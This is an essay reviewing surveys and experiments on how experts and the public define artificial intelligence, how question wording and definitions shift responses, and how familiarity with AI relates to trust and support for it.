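The 2018 American survey defined AI by tasks that "usually require human intelligence", and Pew's primer refers to tasks "that humans typically do". Both definitions belong to the human-behaviour type, but only about a third of the researchers preferred a human-based definition. A respondent who leaves out spam filters because they don't seem human may be applying the pollster's definition faithfully.

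### Interviews with the public and experts

Ratings and tick boxes don't let people explain their answers, so Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts in the United States for *Reflection of Its Creators*. Most of the team worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. According to their published list of questions, they asked both groups what came to mind when they heard "AI", how they would define it, and whether any technology they used every day contained it.

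Humanness and ethics were central themes in both groups. Interviewees described what AI is and isn't like in terms of humanness, the traits that people believe set humans apart from other intelligent things. Ethics was central because both groups saw AI as something that people make and use. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the public and the experts perceived AI similarly but described it slightly differently. In their summary of the interviews in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) add that both groups thought AI reflected its creators' biases and wanted humans to oversee it where the stakes are high, as in healthcare.

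The researchers prefer definitions that leave humans out, but they can still compare AI with humans to explain its limits. An engineer, for example, can define AI as software that pursues goals and still explain that, unlike a nurse, it feels no empathy.

The two groups may also have agreed partly because they were already similar. Of the 25 members of the public, 20 had at least a bachelor's degree and 11 said they had moderate knowledge of AI. Five experts also described their knowledge as "moderate", and one chose "little". Interviews with people who left school at 18 might have revealed larger differences.

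No study since 2022 appears to have repeated the typicality ratings with experts and non-experts. The closest is Loakman and Lin's 2026 survey, in which AI practitioners and the public listed the AI tools they had used in a similar order. Because the survey compared which tools people had used, it can't show whether the two groups now define AI in the same way.

### How often Americans encounter AI

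The gap looks much wider in two American surveys from 2024. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 79% of experts said people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of US adults said they themselves do.

The experts were 1,013 people living in the United States who worked on AI and had published or spoken at one of 21 conferences. These included business events and meetings on ethics as well as technical conferences. Pew Research Center had email addresses for 7,933 potential participants, about one in eight of whom took part. Pew did not weight the answers, because nobody knows what a representative group of AI experts would look like, and it says the answers represent only the experts who responded.

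The two groups also answered different questions. As Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2025) shows, the public read Pew's primer early in the survey and then said how often "you" interact with AI. The experts got no primer and estimated how often "people in the U.S." do. A retired man who rarely goes online could correctly answer "less often" about himself even if an expert correctly gave a higher estimate for Americans in general.

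This probably doesn't explain all of the 52-point gap. The experts probably also counted more things as AI. Their estimate is reasonable if they were thinking of search results, spam filters and social media feeds. Gallup's survey three months later would support it, since 99% of Americans had used at least one such product in the past week. But if the experts were thinking only of chatbots, they were far off, because only a third of adults had ever used one.

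However, some experts may have judged the country by their own habits, since 98% of the experts had used a chatbot. To tell these explanations apart, Pew would need to ask both groups about themselves and about other people, and then ask what they had counted as AI.

### Are lay definitions mistaken?

Some beliefs about these products are wrong however a person defines "AI". For example, someone may think that programmers wrote all of a spam filter's rules when the filter learned from labelled emails. Mistakes about where AI is used can have consequences, because people can hardly object to the decisions of a system they don't know exists. *What Do You Think About AI?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a British survey in which 61% of people had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, but only 18% were aware that AI could be used to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits.

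There is also a case for letting specialists define "artificial intelligence", because the term began as the name of a research field and people usually accept correction on technical terms. Someone who calls a whale a fish will normally back down when a biologist explains that it is a mammal. By the same reasoning, someone who learns that a trained model picks her film recommendations should accept that they come from AI.

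Expert judgement can settle how to classify whales because biologists agree about them, but AI specialists agree much less about what counts as AI. In Krafft and colleagues' survey, four in ten researchers did not class the Roomba as AI. In Poland, both experts and non-experts put chess programs in their top ten examples of AI, although the European Commission does not count one kind of chess program as AI.

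Some specialists think the public makes the opposite mistake and credits AI with too much intelligence. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. About 5% named the public's misunderstanding of AI. One complained that people don't recognise that current AI is "not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". This researcher would sympathise with someone who says her spam filter is just statistics, not AI, although a recognition question would count her answer as wrong.

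A narrower meaning of AI can also be reasonable. Fortuna and Gorbaniuk compare AI to the tomato, which is a fruit to a biologist and a vegetable to a shopper, who reasonably sorts food by how she will cook it. Similarly, someone could use "AI" for machines that do recognisably human things, such as talking, writing or playing chess, and not for software that ranks products. The Polish non-professionals ranked chatbots and chess programs high and product recommendations last, which would fit this meaning. The boundaries of such a category are blurred, as are those of the specialists' category.

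People who hold a false belief about how a product works are making an error. But "error" is a poor word for consistently using "AI" in a narrow sense, at least while specialists can't agree on a broader one. Nobody has measured how much of the disagreement between the public and specialists comes from false beliefs and how much from narrower definitions.

### Experts are more optimistic, but about which AI?

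Experts expect more good from AI than the public does. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 56% of experts and 17% of US adults thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Similarly, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of the AI researchers they surveyed worldwide thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official 2023 survey.

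It is tempting to conclude that experts and the public look at the same technology and judge it differently. But the same numbers could arise if they judged every system identically and merely had different systems in mind. Suppose that 70% of people in both groups would call software that reads medical scans good for the country, and that only 10% would say so of chatbots. If 77% of experts think of the scan software and the rest think of chatbots, then about 56% of experts will give a positive answer:

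0.77 × 70% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 56%

If only 12% of the public think of the scan software, the result is about 17%:

0.12 × 70% + 0.88 × 10% ≈ 17%

These shares are invented, and the real ones are unknown because Pew didn't ask either group what it had in mind. But the example shows that the whole 39-point gap could arise because the two groups were thinking of different things, even if they would judge the same things alike. Two groups could also give the same answer despite a real disagreement, because they had different things in mind.

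Some evidence suggests that experts and non-experts mean different things by "AI". *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey, suggests that respondents who worry about AI making decisions may imagine a more autonomous, general intelligence instead of the statistical models now in wide use. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, the German public thought it much more likely than academic experts did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control. The public may have had a more powerful machine in mind, or may have been less confident that people could control the same one.

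Questions about particular uses of AI leave less room for such differences. The table shows the shares who expected AI to have a positive effect on each area over the next 20 years. Each share is the sum of rounded figures from Pew Research Center's *Topline* (2025).

| Area | Experts (%) | Public (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73 | 23 | 50 |
| The economy | 69 | 22 | 47 |
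| Medical care | 84 | 44 | 40 |
| The news people get | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Elections | 11 | 9 | 2 |

Experts were about as gloomy as the public about AI in elections, perhaps because both groups were thinking of fake videos. The large gap between the two groups on medical care is harder to interpret, since one person might imagine software that spots tumours and another a chatbot that replaces her doctor.

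Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 German adults and 119 academic experts to rate statements about what AI might do, such as creating many jobs. Each person rated 15 statements from the same set of 71. The two groups largely agreed on which outcomes would be better or worse, with a correlation of 0.86 between their average ratings, but the experts were more positive overall. Ratings of specific statements are better evidence of a difference in judgement than answers to one general question, but people rating the statement about jobs could still have had different kinds of AI in mind.

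Pew's question about driving comes closest to ensuring that respondents had the same technology in mind. Pew asked whether AI today would do better or worse than people whose job is to drive someone from one place to another, and nearly everyone must have pictured some kind of self-driving car. Among experts, 51% said AI would do better, compared with 19% of the public. The public was less sure (23% chose "not sure", against 5% of experts), but was also more likely to say that AI would do worse. So at least part of the gap between experts and the public is probably a real difference in judgement.

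The public is not necessarily less optimistic about AI because it knows less. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that scientists have often blamed mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, an explanation that social research has shown to be flawed. Experts also have more to gain from AI. In Pew's surveys, 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally more than harm them, compared with 24% of the public. A machine-learning engineer and a cashier could both answer that question correctly and still disagree, because AI may affect them differently.

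## Experiments that change the word or supply a definition

Experts and the public differ in many ways besides what they mean by "AI", so comparing them can't show how much the meaning matters. Researchers can come closer with an experiment that changes only the name of a technology and assigns the names at random. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two online experiments of this kind, with mostly British participants.

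In the first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" or "computer program", with no description of what the thing did. They rated it on several scales from 1 to 5. The term affected familiarity ratings most. These covered whether people came across the thing in everyday life and whether it seemed new to them. "Computer" averaged 4.3, "computer program" 3.8, "algorithm" 3.3, "artificial intelligence" 3.0 and "sophisticated statistical model" 2.3. The term accounted for 44% of the variation in these ratings. A spam filter is both a computer program and an example of AI, so people who call AI unfamiliar may know the same software well under a plainer name.

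Even spelling out "AI" may change how many people say they understand it. In May 2024 Barna, an American research firm that studies religion and culture, surveyed 1,067 US adults. Barna's *Here's What Happens When You Explain Artificial Intelligence to U.S. Adults* reports that 31% strongly agreed that they understood what "AI" is, compared with 38% for "artificial intelligence". The 7-point difference is better seen as a change in how many people claim to understand AI, because reading the full term doesn't teach anyone how it works. Barna, however, suggests that the full term might boost understanding itself.

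Langer and colleagues also found that people rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than "computer program" and more capable than "sophisticated statistical model". But the term made no detectable difference when people judged whether the technology would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as forecasting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. The researchers suspect that the comparison with a human led people to treat every term as "not a human".

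### One decision under six names

In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, a system at a factory assigns him to check a machine part, based on how often different parts have broken down. In the other, a system at a call centre evaluates his performance from the content and tone of his calls. The system was given one of six names, or was replaced by a manager who made the decision. Each person read only one combination, so each group had only 40 to 48 people. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

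| Who or what decides | Trust, evaluating | Trust, assigning | Fairness, evaluating | Fairness, assigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 | 5.80 | 5.96 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 | 4.05 | 5.56 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 | 3.74 | 5.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 | 3.38 | 5.67 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 | 3.15 | 5.91 |
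| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 | 3.00 | 5.62 |

When the system evaluated Chris, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.2 points more than "artificial intelligence", a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. The gap between "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" was half that size and is much less certain, because it only just passes the usual test of significance and the researchers compared five terms with "artificial intelligence" on each of three outcomes.

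Langer and colleagues describe these differences as overall effects, but the regression figures they cite apply only to the evaluation story. When the system assigned work, people trusted "artificial intelligence" slightly more than an "algorithm" or a "statistical model". A pollster therefore can't assume that "AI" always produces less trust than other terms. The task mattered more than the name. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.5 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating Chris, about twice the largest gap between any two names for the system.

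The third outcome was procedural justice, which the researchers measured with seven questions, such as whether Chris could express his views or appeal. The system's name made no significant difference to this outcome. The researchers suggest that differences on individual questions may have cancelled out in the average. A simpler explanation is that the story gave no sign that Chris could appeal, whatever the system was called.

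This experiment partly repeated an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, who had used only the term "algorithm" and found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a manager who assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four terms, including "algorithm", people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. They rightly conclude that the choice of term can decide whether a study appears to confirm an earlier one, but this makes the terms look more different than they are. The average for "artificial intelligence" (4.94) was significantly lower than the manager's and the average for "robot" (5.14) was not, but the 0.2-point gap between the two terms could easily arise by chance in groups this small.

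### Anxiety and "careful management"

Words may affect anxiety as well as trust. In *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon (2020) identified words related to AI in a preliminary study of 705 people, then tested how those words affected the anxiety of 552 people. They report that participants viewed "computers" more positively than "robots" and "new technologies", which fits the high familiarity of "computer" in the British experiment. But their published abstract gives no effect sizes and no separate result for "artificial intelligence", so it is weak evidence about the effect of using that term in a poll.

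Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of Americans included a wording experiment that found no significant effect. As *General attitudes toward AI* explains, they took a statement from a 2017 European survey that described robots and artificial intelligence as "technologies that require careful management". They randomly varied whether it referred to AI, robots or both. On a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to 2 (totally agree), the averages in *Appendix C* come to 1.49 for AI, 1.46 for AI and robots, and 1.40 for robots. If the wording made no difference, gaps at least this large would still occur about 15% of the time. The share of "don't know" answers didn't differ significantly either.

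With 2,000 respondents, the experiment would probably have detected a big effect if there were one. Even the gap between AI and robots is probably no more than about 0.2 points. But the statement was unlikely to reveal a difference, because an enthusiast and a person who fears a robot uprising can both support careful management. According to GovAI's *Executive summary* of the survey, 82% of Americans agreed with the statement, and most of the rest said they didn't know.

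Europeans agreed just as readily. GovAI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* reports that 88% accepted the original statement about robots and AI in 2017, and 92% accepted a version about AI alone in 2023. Because the surveys were six years apart, the 4-point rise isn't evidence about the effect of the wording.

In the same 2018 survey, the term did change which products people ticked. The two results are compatible. The recognition question was about what the word covers, so a different word should change the answer, but a person might hold the same view on careful management for a factory robot and a chatbot while knowing that they are different things.

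### When a word should matter

Langer and colleagues suggest that a system's name influences people most when they know little else about the system. Their stories included almost no information about how the system worked, so participants had to guess from its name. The researchers expect the name would matter less if people also read, for instance, that the system had been right in 95% of cases, but they didn't test this.

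They also suspect that names matter more when a task is controversial. Average fairness ratings for the six systems varied by 1.05 points when the system evaluated Chris, but by only 0.35 when it assigned him work. Perhaps few people are surprised that software schedules machine maintenance, but they look for clues about what the software is when it judges an employee's tone of voice. This is a reasonable guess at best, because it rests on only two tasks.

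A recent American experiment gave people much more information. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 815 people who had each read seven or eight pages about AI. Four groups read about either large language models or recommendation systems, described in either human-like or neutral terms. For example, the human-like text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the neutral one referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions on topics such as job losses, loss of human control and AI's effect on society.

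The researchers measured how much opinions changed in the groups that read human-like language and subtracted the change in the groups that read neutral language. When they combined the results for both technologies, the data favoured no difference on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. There was very strong evidence that this group became less positive about AI's effect on society. So a single reading session can change opinions, but in this experiment the content of the text mattered more than its style.

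This is compatible with the British result, because Hou and colleagues changed how a text described a technology, while Langer and colleagues changed the term for it. People who have just read eight pages about recommendation systems have little need to infer what those systems are from a few verbs.

The same data could also show whether attitudes depend on which kind of AI people have in mind. If people who read about recommendation systems then rated AI's effect on society differently from people who read about language models, one likely reason would be that the two groups were thinking of different kinds of AI. The main analysis doesn't make this comparison, but the researchers have published the data.

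### Five definitions of AI

A pollster can also keep the term "AI" and tell respondents what it means. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, compared five definitions in an online pilot survey of 250 people. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) lists them. In brief, they were:

1. AI is a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data.
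2. AI is a computer process for making connections in large amounts of data.
3. AI can process large amounts of data and find patterns in it.
4. The same as the third, but AI can't find meaning or make predictions as humans can.
5. The same as the third, but AI has no awareness or consciousness like a human's.

Participants first defined AI in their own words. Many said that it imitates human intelligence, that people create it or that it is a kind of computation, while others described it as an independent, sentient being. They then rated nine statements, such as "AI can do everything that humans can", and answered some unrelated questions. Finally, each participant read one of the five definitions, chosen at random, then said whether their understanding had changed and rated the nine statements again.

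Only 21% said their understanding of AI had changed, but the ratings improved overall, judged by the institute's standard of what is correct. The first and fifth definitions worked best, making people more likely to understand that AI detects patterns in data and less likely to focus on AI as sentient or conscious.

The FrameWorks Institute concludes that simply seeing a definition improves understanding. The pilot can't establish this because it had no group that rated the statements twice without reading a definition. Some of the statements also nearly repeat the definitions. A person who has just read that AI identifies patterns in data will probably agree that AI "is designed to search for patterns in data", so her agreement shows little more than that she paid attention. The ranking of the five definitions is also uncertain, because only about 50 people read each one.

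The first definition would be a useful primer for a question about everyday AI, since it covers spam filters and film recommendations. But it is very broad. A supermarket that uses a spreadsheet to find which products sell best in winter is also identifying patterns in data, and few specialists would call that AI.

Unlike the pilot, the institute's later surveys of 7,867 US adults included control groups who read nothing. One of the texts tested explained that AI sorts spam, detects bank fraud and recommends films. This came close to testing whether learning about everyday uses changes attitudes, but the text ended with a warning that AI must not cause harm. The charts in the institute's methods supplement don't include results for this text. They do show that two texts about the people who design and run AI systems reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans, by about 4% and 6% compared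 with the control group. These effects are modest, but the control group makes them more trustworthy than the pilot's.

### Concern before and after an explanation

Barna tested whether an explanation changes how people feel about AI. In its May 2024 survey, 51% of US adults described AI as "concerning" before reading an explanation and 42% afterwards. The shares who called AI scary or untrustworthy also fell, while the shares who called it constructive or good for people rose.

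The explanation first defined AI as technology that lets machines do tasks that usually require human intelligence. It then said that people use AI in many places without realising it, and gave examples such as voice recognition, suggestions of posts and films, and self-driving cars. It also mentioned generative AI, including ChatGPT and the writing assistant Grammarly.

Barna describes no control group. Some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the survey was for, or because they had thought about AI for a few more minutes. If a second group had answered the same questions twice without reading the explanation, and the share who called AI concerning had fallen from 51% to 47%, the explanation would account for only 5 of the 9 points. Its actual effect could be anywhere from zero to more than 9 points.

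Even if the explanation caused the whole fall, it could have done so in two ways. It may have widened what people meant by "AI", so that someone who had pictured a killer robot now also thought of her film recommendations. Or it may have made AI seem more appealing, since most of its examples are convenient and harmless. It doesn't mention fake videos, police surveillance or software that rejects job applicants. An explanation that included these would have been just as accurate, and might have made people more concerned.

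### A primer before and after ChatGPT

For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, researchers in Switzerland surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after it. To keep the meaning of AI constant while the technology changed, they used a primer in both surveys that defined AI as software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions. Their examples were digital assistants, self-driving cars, personalised recommendations, robot control systems, social media moderation and facial recognition.

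The primer also limited the survey to AI in use today and its obvious further developments. It excluded "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as Skynet and the machines in *I, Robot* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Respondents then judged whether it would be acceptable for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, such as who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and whether to release a prisoner. Averaged over the seven, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%. The share who wanted humans to decide without any help from AI rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly for four or five of the seven decisions (the study gives both numbers).

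The primer was the same in both years, so a change in its wording can't explain the fall. But the researchers admit that they can't be certain it gave everyone the same idea of AI. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. ChatGPT wasn't among the primer's examples, but it fits the description of software that learns from data, and many people must have had it in mind. Acceptance may have fallen partly because more people pictured a chatbot deciding who gets a loan, and partly because they had become warier of the same systems after months of news about AI's mistakes, but the survey can't separate these two explanations.

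The researchers also point out that the primer may have influenced the answers. It may have steered people towards more familiar technologies, and because it called superhuman systems "unrealistic", some people may have been embarrassed to express fears about AI. Mentioning Skynet could instead have reminded people of killer robots they hadn't been thinking about. Everyone read the same text, so the researchers can't measure either effect.

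### What a primer can and cannot fix

A primer can settle some questions about what counts as AI. Respondents who read the Swiss one learn that recommendations do and film robots don't. Using the same primer every year also avoids the doubt about year-to-year comparisons that Pew created when it dropped its description of AI in 2026.

But a primer can't make people use the definition. Kelley and colleagues got similar answers with and without one in their pilot, perhaps because people already thought of AI much as the primer defined it, or because they read the definition and ignored it. Even a respondent who accepts every example has to decide how much weight to give each. If she likes her smart speaker and dislikes facial recognition, her answer to a general question about AI may depend on which she finds more memorable.

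The choice of examples also affects what a survey measures. Barna mentioned film suggestions, the Swiss researchers facial recognition, and Gallup's World Poll defines AI mainly by what generative tools do. The same person could honestly tell one of these pollsters that she is worried about AI and another that she isn't. Giving respondents examples or a definition makes answers easier to compare within a survey but can make them harder to compare across surveys. None of these studies tested how much the choice matters by giving random groups different examples, although the Swiss researchers recommend that future studies vary the definition.

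A primer also makes respondents less representative of the public. Barna's respondents first reacted to "AI" as they understood it in daily life, and then again after reading three paragraphs about it. Most American voters will never read those paragraphs. To predict how they would respond to a politician who promises to regulate "AI", the 51% who found AI concerning at first is probably a better guide than the 42% who did after the explanation.

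## Studies that link familiarity with trust in AI

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) found that Americans with more experience and knowledge of AI were more supportive of self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery and automated cyber defence. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are usually keener to use it. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams measured familiarity differently and asked about different attitudes.

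### A familiarity score from 0 to 5

Horowitz and colleagues questioned 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 as part of an academic election survey. In 2020, respondents could score up to five points for familiarity with AI.

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| "Generally speaking, do you use artificial intelligence at work or at home?" | 1 for work, 1 for home |
| Do you use AI-based systems, such as Pandora or Netflix, to choose music or films? | 1 for yes |
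| Which of four statements about AI is false? (Answer: that machine learning is not a type of AI) | 1 if correct |
| Which of four methods is not supervised learning? (Answer: principal component analysis) | 1 if correct |

Three of the five points are for using something the respondent regards as AI. The published questionnaire doesn't define AI. Unlike the first question, the second strongly implies that Netflix uses AI, so a "yes" may only mean that the respondent watches Netflix.

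The quiz questions are hard, and the questionnaire lists no "don't know" option for them. Someone who guesses both answers has a 44% chance of earning at least one point (1 − 0.75 × 0.75) and earns half a point on average. The mean score was only 1.26, so lucky guesses may account for a good part of it.

Respondents then imagined that each technology could work with little or no human input, and rated their support for that development from 1 to 4. This measures support rather than trust. The table shows how much support changed with each extra point, after adjusting for characteristics such as sex, age, education and party. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

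| Technology | Full score | AI at home or work | Music and films | Quiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0.093* | 0.158* | 0.196* | 0.019 |
| Surgery | 0.100* | 0.200* | 0.200* | −0.004 |
| Cyber defence | 0.061* | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.042 |
| Weapons | −0.012 | 0.088 | 0.024 | −0.143* |

Horowitz and colleagues describe the first three results as increases of 9%, 10% and 6% for people who move from low to high familiarity. But these numbers match the effect of a one-point increase in familiarity. A five-point increase would raise support for self-driving vehicles by about 0.47, roughly the same as the gap between men and women (0.42).

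The positive results come mainly from the questions about use. Quiz scores had no clear relationship with support for vehicles, surgery or cyber defence, and people who did better on the quiz were significantly less supportive of autonomous weapons. The full score conceals this because reported use leaned slightly the other way. (In their text, Horowitz and colleagues call the link between use at home or work and support for weapons significant, but the figures in their appendix fall short of the usual threshold.)

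Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the quiz may have been too difficult. That is plausible, since two hard questions with many lucky guesses measure knowledge poorly, which tends to hide real relationships. It's also possible that using AI doesn't make people more supportive, and that people who already like AI are more likely to use it, or to say they do.

### Tasks people already do themselves

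According to the subtitle of *Adopting AI*, familiarity breeds "both trust and contempt". Horowitz and colleagues say the contempt appears when a machine takes over a task that people are used to doing themselves, such as driving, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on use.

Horowitz and colleagues expected people without a driving licence to support self-driving vehicles more than licence holders, who might resent giving up control. Average support was 2.52 among people without a licence and 2.37 among licence holders, but only 123 people had no licence and the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also expected more support for autonomous surgery than for autonomous vehicles, since patients already let somebody else perform surgery, but they found no significant difference.

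Horowitz and colleagues' best evidence concerns ride-hailing apps such as Uber. Of the 564 people who had never used one before the pandemic, 42% supported self-driving vehicles, compared with more than 60% in every group of users. They conclude that people who already delegate driving to a stranger find it easier to delegate it to a machine. However, people who used ride-hailing more often were also more supportive of autonomous weapons, and the link was almost as strong (0.146 for each step up in frequency, compared with 0.185 for vehicles). Ride-hailing gives people no experience of delegating warfare, so a simpler explanation is that people who use these apps are more open to new technology.

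People were also less willing to ride in a self-driving vehicle (2.19 in 2020) than to support the technology in general (2.41). Horowitz and colleagues report a similar gap for surgery, but their published questionnaire has no question about undergoing an autonomous operation. The closest question is about letting AI allocate scarce healthcare resources.

Autonomous weapons had the least support, at 2.03 in 2020, down from 2.20 in 2018. But support was 2.31 when the question mentioned a mission of high importance to national security. Changing the situation therefore affected support much more than an extra point of familiarity did.

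### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, two of them from the same team, later built a longer familiarity measure and compared it with what people did. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), surveyed 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from nine countries, including the United States, and had answered in 2022.

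The familiarity score runs from 0 to 1 and has three equal parts: exposure, knowledge and experience. The exposure part uses a select-all question about whether people hear about AI from the news or friends, follow AI news closely, or have studied or worked with it. The knowledge part uses two quiz questions. The experience part covers programming, a degree in science or engineering, and the use of nine kinds of application, including translation sites, film recommendations, search engines and self-driving cars.

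Kahn and colleagues asked people whether they had used each of nine applications, and then asked, "As far as you know, do each of the following applications use AI?" An application counts as experience only if the answer to both questions is yes. A woman who has used seven of the nine but thinks only two of them use AI gets the same score as someone who has used only those two. Because the researchers recorded the two answers separately, anyone with the data could work out how much of a low score comes from not using the applications and how much from not thinking they use AI.

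One quiz question, about the types of AI, has a debatable answer key. The answer marked correct is supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Those are types of machine learning, so a specialist in older, rule-based AI might reasonably choose "none of the above".

An earlier version of the score gave knowledge a weight of one fifth, because only 25 of 9,000 people had answered both quiz questions correctly. Among the cadets, 33 of 236 did, so Kahn and colleagues raised the weight to a third. The cadets averaged 0.41 and the public 0.25. The new weights made little difference to these averages, which would have been about 0.39 and 0.25 with the old ones. Some of the gap between the cadets and the public must be due to the three years between the surveys, during which ChatGPT was released.

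### Similar trust, different behaviour

Despite this gap in familiarity, the two groups had almost the same trust score, 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public. Kahn and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but they counted each person ten times, once for each task in the experiment. If they had counted each person once, the difference would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for significance.

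The trust score combines responses to seven statements, including that AI is exciting, that it is dangerous and that it is sinister. Cadets and the public had similar average scores but differed widely on some statements. Kahn and colleagues calculated net agreement by subtracting the percentage who disagreed with each statement from the percentage who agreed. Cadets, the more familiar group, had higher net agreement than the public that AI has many beneficial applications (88 against 73), but lower net agreement that it is, on balance, more accurate than humans (−7 against 27).

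In the experiment, participants judged whether the aircraft in each picture was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, while members of the public did so in 9.0%. This over-reliance is known as automation bias.

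Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. It seems to be a share of nearly all the easier trials with AI advice (702 people × 5 trials × 45% ≈ 1,580, and the published total is 1,592). If so, it counts trials in which people kept their answer because the AI had agreed with it.

Kahn and colleagues found that the familiarity score did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. In a regression that also included trust, sex, age and accuracy in the practice rounds, the only significant predictor was being a cadet. This result fits poorly with their suggestion that education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, although a regression that assumes a straight-line relationship could miss a more complicated one. In the larger survey from which the public sample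 came, two of the same researchers had found that automation bias both rises and falls as AI background increases.

The cadets may have been cautious because of their military training or because they were better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public got 52%, hardly better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The regression adjusts for practice accuracy and shows no clear effect, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

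The trust score didn't predict behaviour either. This fits the distinction that Everett and colleagues draw between trust as an attitude and trusting behaviour.

### People who know less but want AI more

In four polls by Tully and colleagues, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. The researchers also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company, and all of them said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

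Tully and colleagues then ran seven studies and found the opposite in nearly all of them. The table shows how much the outcome changed with each extra correct answer on a test of AI literacy, which they define as objective knowledge about AI.

| Study | Participants | Outcome | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four statements about AI | Negative (used a national index, not a test) |
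| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the same four statements (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
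| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks |

Study 4 best represents Americans in general because its sample matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. In that study, people with ten more correct answers out of 25 were about one point less favourable to AI on a seven-point scale, a substantial difference. In Study 5, people with ten more correct answers out of 17 were only 0.4 points less favourable.

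In Study 1, Tully and colleagues compared countries using an index of AI talent, based on measures such as job titles, coursework and programming activity. Agreement with the four statements was about 6 percentage points lower in a country with twice another's index, or closer to 4 points lower after they adjusted for life expectancy, education and income. But a pattern among countries may not hold among the people within them. Countries with many AI engineers might have more sceptical populations for reasons unrelated to people's knowledge of AI.

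Only Study 3 measured what people had done, and it relied on their own reports. The title of Tully, Longoni and Appel's summary for marketers, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), therefore goes further than most of the evidence, which is about what people say they would prefer.

### What the literacy tests measure

Studies 2, 4 and 6 used a 25-question test, and Studies 3, 5 and 7 used a 17-question test. To make the shorter test, Tully and colleagues had the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT each write a question for every skill in a published list of 17 AI literacy skills, then chose the better question for each skill. In the first question, which tests recognition of AI, people choose which of four things does not use AI. The options are a basic calculator (the correct answer), self-driving cars, Google's search algorithm and chatbots. Other questions are about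 how machines learn from labelled data, what sensors do and who is responsible for the ethics of an AI system.

The longer test covers much more than AI, including a data-security standard for payment cards, the American law on health records and where not to store passwords. Someone could do well on these questions by being careful online. Scores on the shorter test had a correlation of 0.51 with general knowledge. But when Tully and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge in Study 3, people with lower AI literacy still reported using AI more.

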